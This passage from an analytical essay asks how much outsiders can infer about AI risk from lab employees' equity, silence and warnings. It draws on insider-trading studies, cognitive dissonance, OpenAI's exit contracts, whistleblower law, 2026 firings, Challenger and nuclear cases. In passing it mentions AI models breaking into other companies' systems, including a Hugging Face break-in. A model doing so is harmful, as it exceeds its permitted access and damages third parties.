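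A large shareholding is therefore decent evidence that the owner doesn't expect the company to fail soon, but it doesn't show that anyone has looked hard at the less likely disasters. Regular share sales aren't evidence of fear. Anthropic's founders, who sold a small part of their shares at the listing, fit the bank executives' pattern quite well.

### Retirement savings in the employer's stock

Ordinary employees can make the same mistake with less money to fall back on. In *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (2001), Shlomo Benartzi studied how employees of large American firms invested their retirement savings. Employees put about 10% of the contributions they controlled into their firm's stock where it had done worst over the previous ten years, and about 40% where it had done best. The firms whose employees put in more did not go on to do better,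 so the employees were apparently assuming that past performance would continue rather than using inside knowledge.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *Employees’ Investment Decisions about Company Stock*, confirmed the effect of high past returns with data on 94,191 savers. Other employees may hardly have thought about the company. According to NBER's research summary *The Purchase of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans*, many seem to split their money evenly between the funds the plan offers, so if one of four choices is company stock, a quarter of the money goes there. They also treat the design of the plan as advice from the employer.

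Enron is the famous example. At the end of 2000, about 62% of the money in the energy company's retirement plan was in Enron shares, which were trading above $80. Within a year the shares were below $1 and the company was bankrupt, so many employees lost their jobs and most of their savings at the same time.

Jeffrey Skilling resigned as Enron's chief executive in August 2001 and sold 500,000 shares the next month. A jury later convicted him of insider trading over that sale. He had seen the accounts, while most of the staff had seen only a rising share price and cheerful messages from management, so his sale was better evidence about Enron than the calm of thousands of employees.

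Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between the spring tender offer and the November listing. Benartzi's evidence suggests that its staff would be keen to hold the stock after such a rise even if they had learned nothing reassuring about the company, let alone AI.

### How a worker comes to believe a dangerous job is safe

Traders and savers may simply have failed to see a danger. George Akerlof and William Dickens explained in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982) how people might know about a danger at first and then stop believing in it. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when a belief clashes with something they have chosen to do. FEE, an American free-market foundation, summarizes the argument, which runs roughly like this:

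1. A worker takes a hazardous job because it pays more, and at this point he knows the risk.
2. He now has to live with the fear, and with the thought that he may have chosen badly. Believing that the job is safe relieves both.
3. The belief lasts, because he can't switch it off when it stops being useful.
4. When safety equipment becomes available, he doesn't buy it, because he no longer thinks he needs it.

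A simplified example shows why this can pay. Suppose he has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost him $500,000, which is an expected loss of $5,000 a year. In the first year he can't protect himself. In the second he can buy equipment for $2,000 that removes the danger. A year of fear is as bad for him as losing $4,000. His costs over the two years are:

stay realistic = $5,000 risk + $4,000 fear + $2,000 equipment = $11,000  
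believe the job is safe = $5,000 risk + $5,000 risk = $10,000

The worker is $1,000 better off fooling himself, even though he then runs a risk he could have removed cheaply. If the law made everyone use the safety equipment, he could believe whatever he liked and his costs would fall to $7,000. This is why Akerlof and Dickens thought safety laws could help even workers who saw no need for them.

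An outsider who sees the worker turn down the safety equipment could correctly conclude that he thinks the danger is small. But the outsider would be wrong to trust his judgment more because he works there, since working there is what changed his mind.

Workers often seem to judge their risks quite well, so it is unclear how common denial is. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a study of 496 workers in which more people called their jobs dangerous in industries with more injuries. In the safest industries, 24% did. An article in the policy magazine Regulation (1991) reports that workers at four chemical plants put their accident risk at the published rate, though awareness of health risks was probably less adequate. According to *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, workers in risky jobs often start without fully understanding the danger, learn about it from experience, and quit if the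 wage doesn't make up for it.

Feedback probably explains the difference. A logger who believes the work is safe will soon see a colleague hurt, but a chemical worker whose exposure may cause cancer in 20 years gets no such correction. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would give no feedback until it was too late, so people could hold comfortable beliefs about it for a long time. Smaller accidents, such as models breaking into other companies' systems, do give some feedback, and they alarmed people at the labs this summer.

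### When denial spreads through an organization

In Akerlof and Dickens's model, each worker fools himself independently of the others. Roland Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, argued in *Groupthink* (2013) that denial spreads through an organization when one person's denial harms the people around them.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer has her savings invested in her company and hears bad news about its main project. If she faces the news, she can avoid losing $25,000 by moving some of her money, but she will worry. The worry is as bad for her as losing a tenth of the amount she still expects to lose.

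| What her colleagues do | Loss she expects | Cost of worrying | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face the news and shrink the project | $100,000 | $10,000 | Faces it, since $10,000 is less than $25,000 |
| Ignore the news and carry on | $400,000 | $40,000 | Looks away, since $40,000 is more than $25,000 |

Her colleagues are in the same position. If most of them are realistic, the future is bearable enough for everyone to face, but widespread denial makes it so grim that each would rather not look. The same people with the same facts can end up in either state. Staff tend to pick up realism or denial from their leaders, because leaders' decisions most affect how bad things will get.

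Denial tends not to spread when it helps other people. If a colleague's groundless optimism makes him work harder on something useful to everyone, the others' prospects look a little better, and they can face the future more easily.

Bénabou's model shows that shared denial is possible, which would explain the traders' decisions about their own housing. An honest mistake would explain them too, and Cheng and colleagues say that their tests can't identify the reason. If an AI lab that ignores the danger makes the outcome worse for everybody, as it would in a race, the model predicts that its denial could spread to its rivals.

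### Comfort and alarm inside an AI lab

Comfortable beliefs seem especially easy to hold at a frontier lab, where the pay is very high, the work is interesting, and friends and relatives are impressed. The factory worker who fooled himself about the danger went without equipment that would have protected him. An AI researcher loses almost nothing by fooling herself, because admitting the danger would frighten her and resigning would barely reduce her own chance of dying in a catastrophe.

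Good pay doesn't keep everyone at the labs calm. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks are well paid and still frightened. Staff at some labs may be mostly calm, if Jacob Coxon was right about OpenAI's.

But a researcher who can't persuade herself that AI is safe can instead relieve the dissonance by persuading herself that her own work makes it safer. She can then keep her job, her pay and her self-respect while still being frightened of AI. Jeff Wu's remark that Anthropic needed to believe its competitors were wicked fits this well. At a lab that talks constantly about danger, pay probably distorts people's beliefs about their own effect more than their beliefs about the risk. This gives outsiders more reason to doubt such a researcher when she says "it's better that we build it" than when she says "it could kill us".

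Alarm can also grow for reasons unrelated to evidence. Someone whose job is to find dangerous behavior in models wins praise for finding it, while a colleague who keeps calling the results unremarkable may not rise far in a safety team. Fear can also be flattering, because it is more exciting to believe that your work will help decide whether humanity survives than that it will slightly improve a chatbot. Bénabou wrote about denial of bad news, but leaders could plausibly spread exaggerated alarm in much the same way.

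The alarmed staff could still be right. Firefighters probably think about house fires more than they need to, but they also know much more than most people about which wiring is likely to start one.

### How to tell comfort from alarm

In a 2021 survey, people at MIRI, a safety nonprofit, gave far higher estimates of the risk from AI than people at OpenAI did, but the survey can't show why. OpenAI's pay may have made its staff too calm, or MIRI's culture may have made its staff too afraid. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, ideally starting before they join a lab, and see how their estimates change.

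| Evidence | If pay breeds comfort | If the workplace breeds alarm | If staff are learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates after joining | Fall, most among those with the most equity | Rise, even among recruiters and lawyers | Change most among staff who see test results |
| Estimates after leaving for family reasons | Rise | Fall | Stay put until there is news |
| Forecasts of next year's AI accidents | Too few | Too many | About right |
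| Differences between labs | Follow the value of the staff's shares | Follow what the leaders say | Shrink as staff see similar results |

Luck with share prices offers a particularly good way to test whether money affects how people judge AI risk. Two engineers who joined the same lab a few months apart may do the same work and see the same models, yet one may be $20 million richer because her grant came before a jump in the valuation. If the richer engineers are consistently calmer about the risk, money is the likely reason. A researcher could also compare people who accepted a job offer with people who refused one, if both groups gave their risk estimates before the offer arrived.

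Forecasts of accidents would be easier to collect, and outsiders could check them within a year, though they would say less about extinction.

The precautions lab staff take against hacking are also a rough equivalent of the traders' houses. Nobody can protect a family against extinction, but people who expect AI to make hacking much worse can keep offline backups and spread their savings over several banks. If lab staff do this far more than engineers at ordinary software companies, they probably believe their own warnings about hacking. If they don't, they probably aren't very worried, though outsiders would still have to find out whether they should be.

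## Can money, contracts and dismissal keep employees quiet?

An AI researcher's silence about danger may be weaker evidence of what she believes than the mortgage traders' failure to sell their houses, because the traders were free to sell and she may not be free to speak. She may have signed a contract, fear for her job, or hold shares that would lose value if she talked. She may also have objected in private, as engineers did before some well-known accidents, only for managers to overrule them.

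Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee with nothing alarming to report has a 98% chance of staying silent. An employee who has found a serious safety problem has a 60% chance of going public if she can speak freely, but a 5% chance if speaking would cost her most of her savings.

likelihood ratio for safety, free to speak = 98% ÷ 40% ≈ 2.5  
likelihood ratio for safety, speech very costly = 98% ÷ 95% ≈ 1.03

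So pressure to keep quiet makes silence nearly worthless as evidence of safety, but it doesn't turn silence into evidence of danger.

A secret is also harder to keep when more people know it. If three employees know about a failed safety test and each independently has a 5% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is 14%. If a hundred know, the chance is above 99%. Money, contracts and the threat of dismissal should therefore be much better at hiding shortened tests and near misses, which fewer people probably know about, than at hiding a model's break-in at another company.

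### OpenAI's exit contracts

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the non-disparagement agreement in OpenAI's exit papers lasted for life and barred former employees from revealing that it existed. They could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign or later broke its terms.

The documents governing employees' equity required anyone leaving to sign a release, a promise not to sue, within 60 days or lose their vested units. The release OpenAI then offered had extra terms, including the ban on criticism. A commenter quoted in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a forum discussion from the time, called this a trick, because a departing employee could have had a lawyer draft a release without those terms. Another post, *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, suggested that people who took legal advice before leaving could probably keep both their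 equity and their freedom to speak.

They had little time to get that advice. In a second article on May 22, Piper described two cases in which OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign. One former employee hired a lawyer and declined the first offer. The company then pointed out that it could exclude him from future share sales, which would have left him with equity he couldn't sell.

The day after the first article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in the documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI these powers and carried Altman's signature. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so he may not have known. But other executives had signed exit letters that stated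 the threat plainly.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released people from existing bans, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them. Former staff have used that freedom. In April 2025, for example, twelve of them filed a court brief opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure.

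The threat worked even if OpenAI never carried it out, because people deciding whether to sign couldn't know that it wouldn't. Outsiders can therefore learn almost nothing from the silence of people who left OpenAI before late May 2024, and not much more from their friendly farewell notes. But the pressure didn't work on everyone. Jan Leike publicly criticized the company's priorities on the day Piper's first article came out, and Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign.

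Anthropic had used similar but milder terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, but that the company had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the clauses and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Departing employees who refused Anthropic's terms would have lost severance pay, usually a few months' salary, so far more people could afford to refuse.

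### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
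3. They would support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as those bodies, provided that they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who shared confidential information about risks with the public after other channels had failed.

Seven of the thirteen people who signed the request for permission to speak gave their names. Five had left OpenAI, one had left Google DeepMind, and the seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at DeepMind. He was the only current employee of any lab to sign openly, and he said he had no particular complaint about his employer. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

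The signers did not reveal any specific danger. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* sympathized with them but said the safety argument had begun to feel tedious, since the harms from language models so far had been more funny than terrifying. The lack of detail is hard to interpret. The signers may have had no secrets worth telling, or they may have kept quiet because OpenAI had lifted its ban on criticism but not their confidentiality agreements.

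The companies have since met some of the demands. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up most of their bans on criticism. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic promised the same month not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. California law now requires the largest labs to have an anonymous internal channel. Staff at several labs criticize their employers in public, which is most of what the third demand was for. No frontier lab appears to have accepted the fourth. Companies risk little by permitting opinions, but a promise to tolerate leaks, even as a last resort, would let individual employees decide when to reveal company secrets.

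### What shares do to a potential whistleblower

Equity can give an employee a financial reason to stay silent even without a threatening contract. If an Anthropic employee with the average $44 million of equity disclosed a safety problem and the share price fell by 10%, she would lose $4.4 million. Her colleagues would together lose about $23 billion, and she would have to face them at work. She couldn't protect herself by selling first, because the lock-up covers most of her shares and trading on such a secret would be illegal.

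Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, studied stock options granted to ordinary employees at US companies accused of misstating their accounts. An employee with many options loses a lot when a scandal lowers the share price, and so has a financial reason to keep quiet. The accused firms granted ordinary staff more options while they were misreporting than comparable firms did. Among the accused firms, those that granted more were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation.

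The pattern is consistent with managers using options to buy silence, but it could also have arisen without that intent. A company that overstates its results may also have a soaring share price, ambitious plans and many new hires, and so grant more options for ordinary reasons. The study could include only misreporting that came to light. If options kept some frauds secret, those frauds are missing from the data and the true effect is larger than the measured one.

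Frontier labs grant equity to nearly all their employees because they compete for staff, so the grants aren't a sign that the labs have something to hide. But if an employee does find something a lab wants to hide, the equity could still keep them quiet.

Employees who speak up anyway often suffer for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or having their duties changed significantly.

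Money can also encourage employees to speak up. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of what it recovers, and the whistleblowers in the study who won such rewards received about $47 million on average. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people elsewhere knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

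Nobody offers an AI researcher a comparable reward for reporting a dangerous model. But an AI safety researcher who loses one job can probably find another within weeks, while an accountant who exposes her employer may never work in finance again. The 82% figure is a guide to how employers react, but it probably overstates how much their reaction would harm an AI safety researcher.

### What the law protects

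Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a broken rule. That works for fraud, but a lab can build something extremely dangerous without breaking any law. The whistleblower rules that matter most to lab employees handle this gap differently.

| Law | Whose reports it covers | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if legal | In force since January 2026 |
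| California's SB 53 | All employees of frontier developers | Violations of the act | In force since January 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI company employees | A substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security, or a violation of law | A bill, not enacted by mid-October 2026 |
| EU AI Act and 2019 whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act and other EU law | Combined since August 2026 |
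| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers | Likely danger to anyone's health or safety, or a breach of law | In force since 1999 |

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the law's two levels of protection. It adds that the boundary of the narrower group is unclear and that the rules cover only employees whose contracts fall under California law. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so he would probably have been outside the narrower group, protected if he reported a broken rule but not if he reported a danger that broke no law.

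The danger must also be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

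SB 53 also limits who may hear the warning. The text reproduced by CounselStack lists the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate. Journalists, outside evaluators and the public aren't on the list, so none of the September posts on X would have qualified. The law is useful within these limits. It bars contracts that block a protected report. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53*, it also requires large developers to run the anonymous channel and lets employees who win in court recover their lawyers' fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the person who made the report every month and its directors every quarter, leaving out any director whom the report accuses.

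The federal bill would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Congress passes a defense bill every year, so the amendment was the proposal's best chance of becoming law. By mid-October the House and a Senate committee had passed their versions of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but the two chambers had not agreed on a final law.

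Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in legal protection with a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government agency. They think it is unclear whether any existing law would have protected her, because federal protection for private-sector workers is tied to specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only violations of the law. SB 53 would have protected her only if she held a job it covers and had good reason to expect a disaster above its threshold. The federal bill would have required only a substantial and specific danger to the public.

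The EU's whistleblower directive covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. An employee who thinks her company is ignoring such a risk can therefore report it as a breach. The directive also protects people who go to the press if they reasonably believe the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. But most frontier researchers work in California, and DeepMind's London staff come under British rather than EU law.

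Anthropic's listing also brought its staff under a US law, passed after the Enron scandal, that protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer is deceiving shareholders. Anthropic made many statements about safety in its prospectus. If a researcher reasonably believed that one of them was fraudulent, she could report it as securities fraud, even if no rule covered the danger itself.

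None of these laws would clearly protect someone for voicing the belief, which Evan Hubinger holds, that AI could kill everyone within a decade, because doing so doesn't report a violation or a specific danger from one company's model. In practice, people who voice this belief rely on their employers to tolerate it.

### How freely researchers speak

Employers have often been quite tolerant in 2026, because the best researchers are scarce and hard to replace. Curi found that companies' loose policies let them criticize their own industry frequently on X. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best people.

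OpenAI's staff have also changed what the company does. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions were changing mainly because of what it was seeing in its own technology.

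In June 2024, four OpenAI employees were willing to sign a mild letter only anonymously. By October 2026, 394 of their colleagues had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though with management's approval. Outsiders who still assume that everyone at OpenAI has been silenced are out of date.

But the power belongs to people a rival would quickly hire. A recruiter, a contractor who labels data or an engineer whose visa depends on her job has much less of it. Nearly all the criticism has been opinion about AI, the race to build it or company policy, and employees have rarely disclosed confidential facts about a particular model.

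### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. They were accused of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organization, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

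All three had recently criticized the industry in public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quoted their posts from the days after Coxon resigned. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. Wang wrote that speeding toward AI that improves itself was dangerous. Korbak, who lost his job about three weeks later, wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so.

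The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, which they published on October 8. Their explanations differ:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
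- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He says that senior people knew about the work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access, which it failed to do, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

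They also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They said nobody had asked them about a rumor involving a board-level memo.

OpenAI rejected this account the next day, saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) quoted the company as saying it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI added that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR.

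Outsiders can't settle who is right, because fired employees have reputations to protect and a company may have legal reasons for not publishing details. Still, criticism alone is a poor explanation for the dismissals, since other OpenAI employees had said similar things and kept their jobs. Two of the three people dismissed had been in unusually close contact with outside organizations, and both sides agree that the dispute was about how information was handled. The firings suggest that OpenAI employees can say "AI may kill us" fairly safely, but take a serious risk if they tell outsiders what they have seen when the rules are unclear.

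The reasons for two earlier dismissals were just as unclear. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He had sent the board a memo criticizing the company's security, and he said the company told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he also said a lawyer had asked about his loyalty to the company. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure. In January 2026 it fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed sexual content in ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

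OpenAI may have been right in all of these cases, but an employee deciding whether to report a problem can't check the evidence any more than an outsider can. She knows only that several people who raised concerns later lost their jobs, and that alone may keep her quiet. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak.

### How far to discount silence

Silence about a general fear of AI and silence about a particular safety problem should be discounted by different amounts. The table gives rough guesses of the chance that an insider with a concern would voice it publicly. The number in brackets is the likelihood ratio for one person's silence, calculated as in the example above.

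| Company and period | General fear of AI | A specific safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| People leaving OpenAI before late May 2024 | 10% (1.1) | 3% (1.0) |
| OpenAI, June 2024 to September 2026 | 35% (1.5) | 15% (1.2) |
| OpenAI since October 2026 | 30% (1.4) | 5% (1.0) |
| Anthropic in 2026 | 50% (2.0) | 15% (1.2) |
| Google DeepMind in 2026 | 20% (1.2) | 10% (1.1) |
| Meta and xAI in 2026 | 10% (1.1) | 5% (1.0) |

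Anthropic has the highest figure for general fear because its researchers contradicted the company's calm public tone weeks before its share sale and kept their jobs. The figures for Meta and xAI are low mainly because few of their staff have spoken. Silence at those two companies is the hardest to interpret, since it could also mean that few staff are worried.

No company gets a high figure in the last column. When a lab's employees report no problems with its newest model, outsiders should take very little reassurance from that and should rely instead on evaluators with access to the model. OpenAI could improve its figure fairly easily by doing what the three people it fired asked it to do, which was to set out in writing how staff may work with outside safety organizations. An employee who had found a problem would then at least know whom she could tell.

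## Did insiders' warnings about hazardous technologies prove right?

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the solid-fuel booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Six months before a shuttle launch, he warned the right people in writing about a danger he had found, and they launched anyway. His case and a few others test whether people who work on a hazardous technology can judge its physical danger, whereas the finance studies tested whether insiders can foresee a fall in a share price.

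### Challenger

In January 1985 Boisjoly inspected boosters from the coldest shuttle launch so far. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between a booster's sections, and in two joints hot gas had blown past the first ring. He blamed the cold, because cold rubber springs back into shape slowly. His *Pre-Disaster Background* describes tests that supported him. When the gap between two metal plates opened, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with both, but a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds and one at 50°F for more than ten minutes. In a launch, hot gas could get through within the first 0.6 seconds.

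On July 31, 1985, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the shuttle's booster joints could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order--loss of human life". His boss stamped the memo private. In October he spoke about the joints to about 130 outside experts, but NASA told him not to mention how urgent the problem was. The next five shuttle flights returned safely, so his warning would have looked like a false alarm on January 27, 1986, the day before the Challenger disaster.

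That evening he and his colleagues urged NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning, when they expected the seals to be at about 29°F. They opposed launching with the seals below 53°F, the coldest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA asked him several times to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. According to Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting*, Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, and the general manager told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives voted, without the engineers, to approve the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

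The evidence was less clear that night than it looks now. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had also argued against launching, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that much of the data was inconclusive, because the second-worst leak had happened on one of the warmest launches. Boisjoly didn't think disaster was certain. On the morning of the launch he told colleagues he hoped for a safe flight that burned the seals almost through, so that someone with authority would stop the flights.

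Speaking out ended his career, though most of the consequences came after the accident. He gave his memos to the commission, and the company then kept him away from NASA. By July he was on sick leave, and he later lived on disability pay of 60% of his salary, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*. He had not resigned or gone to the press before the accident. Outsiders judging the shuttle in 1985 by the public behavior of Thiokol's engineers would have seen nothing alarming.

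### The engineers' numbers and the managers' numbers

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The high figures came from working engineers and the low ones from management. The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, so we can compare both with what happened:

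losses expected by engineers = 135 ÷ 100 ≈ 1.4  
losses expected by managers = 135 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.001

NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. If its managers' estimate of the risk had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

The engineers were still too optimistic about the early flights. NASA later calculated that the chance of disaster had been 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, according to a newspaper report that Westgard (2011) quotes in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*. By those figures, the chance that all 24 flights before the Challenger disaster would return safely was about 7%, so NASA either was lucky or later overestimated the risk. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

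Engineers also disagreed with each other about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall center said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. NASA never lost a shuttle to a main engine failure. If the risk had been 2 in 100, the chance of such a good record would have been about 7%, so the consultant probably overestimated the risk, though NASA kept improving the engines.

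Feynman also shows that an outsider with the launch records could have estimated the risk much more accurately than NASA's managers did, without help from any insider. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought about 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100.

### The General Electric engineers

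In February 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division and called in the press. Gregory Minor had designed safety and control systems, Richard Hubbard had designed control rooms, and Dale Bridenbaugh had led an industry group that reviewed containments, the structures meant to hold in radiation after an accident. They gave up well-paid jobs to campaign for a California ballot measure that would have curbed new reactors. Voters rejected the measure that June.

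Time's *The San Jose Three* reported that nobody doubted the sincerity of the three who resigned, but that they offered no new arguments for their change of heart. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a group that taught reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to the hazards. Their resignations were therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three independent ones.

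Bridenbaugh's most specific complaint was about the Mark I containment, which was supposed to force escaping steam into a pool of water if a pipe broke. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mark I Short-Term Program* confirms that the designers had not explicitly allowed for how hard air and steam would hit the pool. But the problem was already known half a year before the resignations, when Iowa Electric Light and Power Company's *Mark I Containment Program Status Report* (1975) described the industry's review of it. The dispute was over what to do in the meantime. Bridenbaugh later said, in an interview carried by Today, that he had wanted some plants shut until the analysis was complete, and that General Electric and the utilities refused.

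In March 1976 the NRC assured a congressman that the three men's concerns were receiving "adequate consideration" (NRC 1976). In 1979 it declared the containment problem an unresolved safety issue, which it did not close until 1982, according to the NRC's *Mark I Long-Term Program*.

| What the engineers claimed | The later record |
|---|---|
| The Mark I design left out important forces | Right; owners had to reassess their plants and strengthen them where necessary |
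| Nobody could prevent major accidents | Largely right; Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) followed |
| Uranium would soon run short and force the world to rely on plutonium fuel | Wrong so far |
| Reactors and nuclear weapons seriously endangered all life on Earth | No reactor accident has come close; the claim about weapons remains untested |

The last two claims come from the resignation letter of Minor (1976). The more sweeping claims have held up worse. Even the major accidents did less harm than his letter implied they might. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten accidents with damage to a reactor core in more than 19,000 reactor-years, or one per 1,900 reactor-years, and suggests that this rate overstates the present risk. Ten years after Fukushima, UN scientists had documented no harm to residents'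 health that they could attribute directly to radiation, according to the UN Information Service (2021).

Five of Fukushima's six reactors had Mark I containments, so reporters went back to Bridenbaugh in 2011. ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011) made the resignations sound like a protest against that one design. Bridenbaugh himself believed General Electric's retrofits had dealt with the flaws he knew about, though he still considered the Mark I "a little more susceptible" to a loss of containment. The accident also began differently, when a tsunami cut the power that ran the cooling. Press coverage 35 years after the resignations focused on the claim that seemed to have come true and left out the one about a uranium shortage.

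### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Business Insider reported that eight months before the first crash, one Boeing employee asked another, "Would you put your family on a Max simulator trained aircraft? I wouldn't," and the colleague answered, "No."

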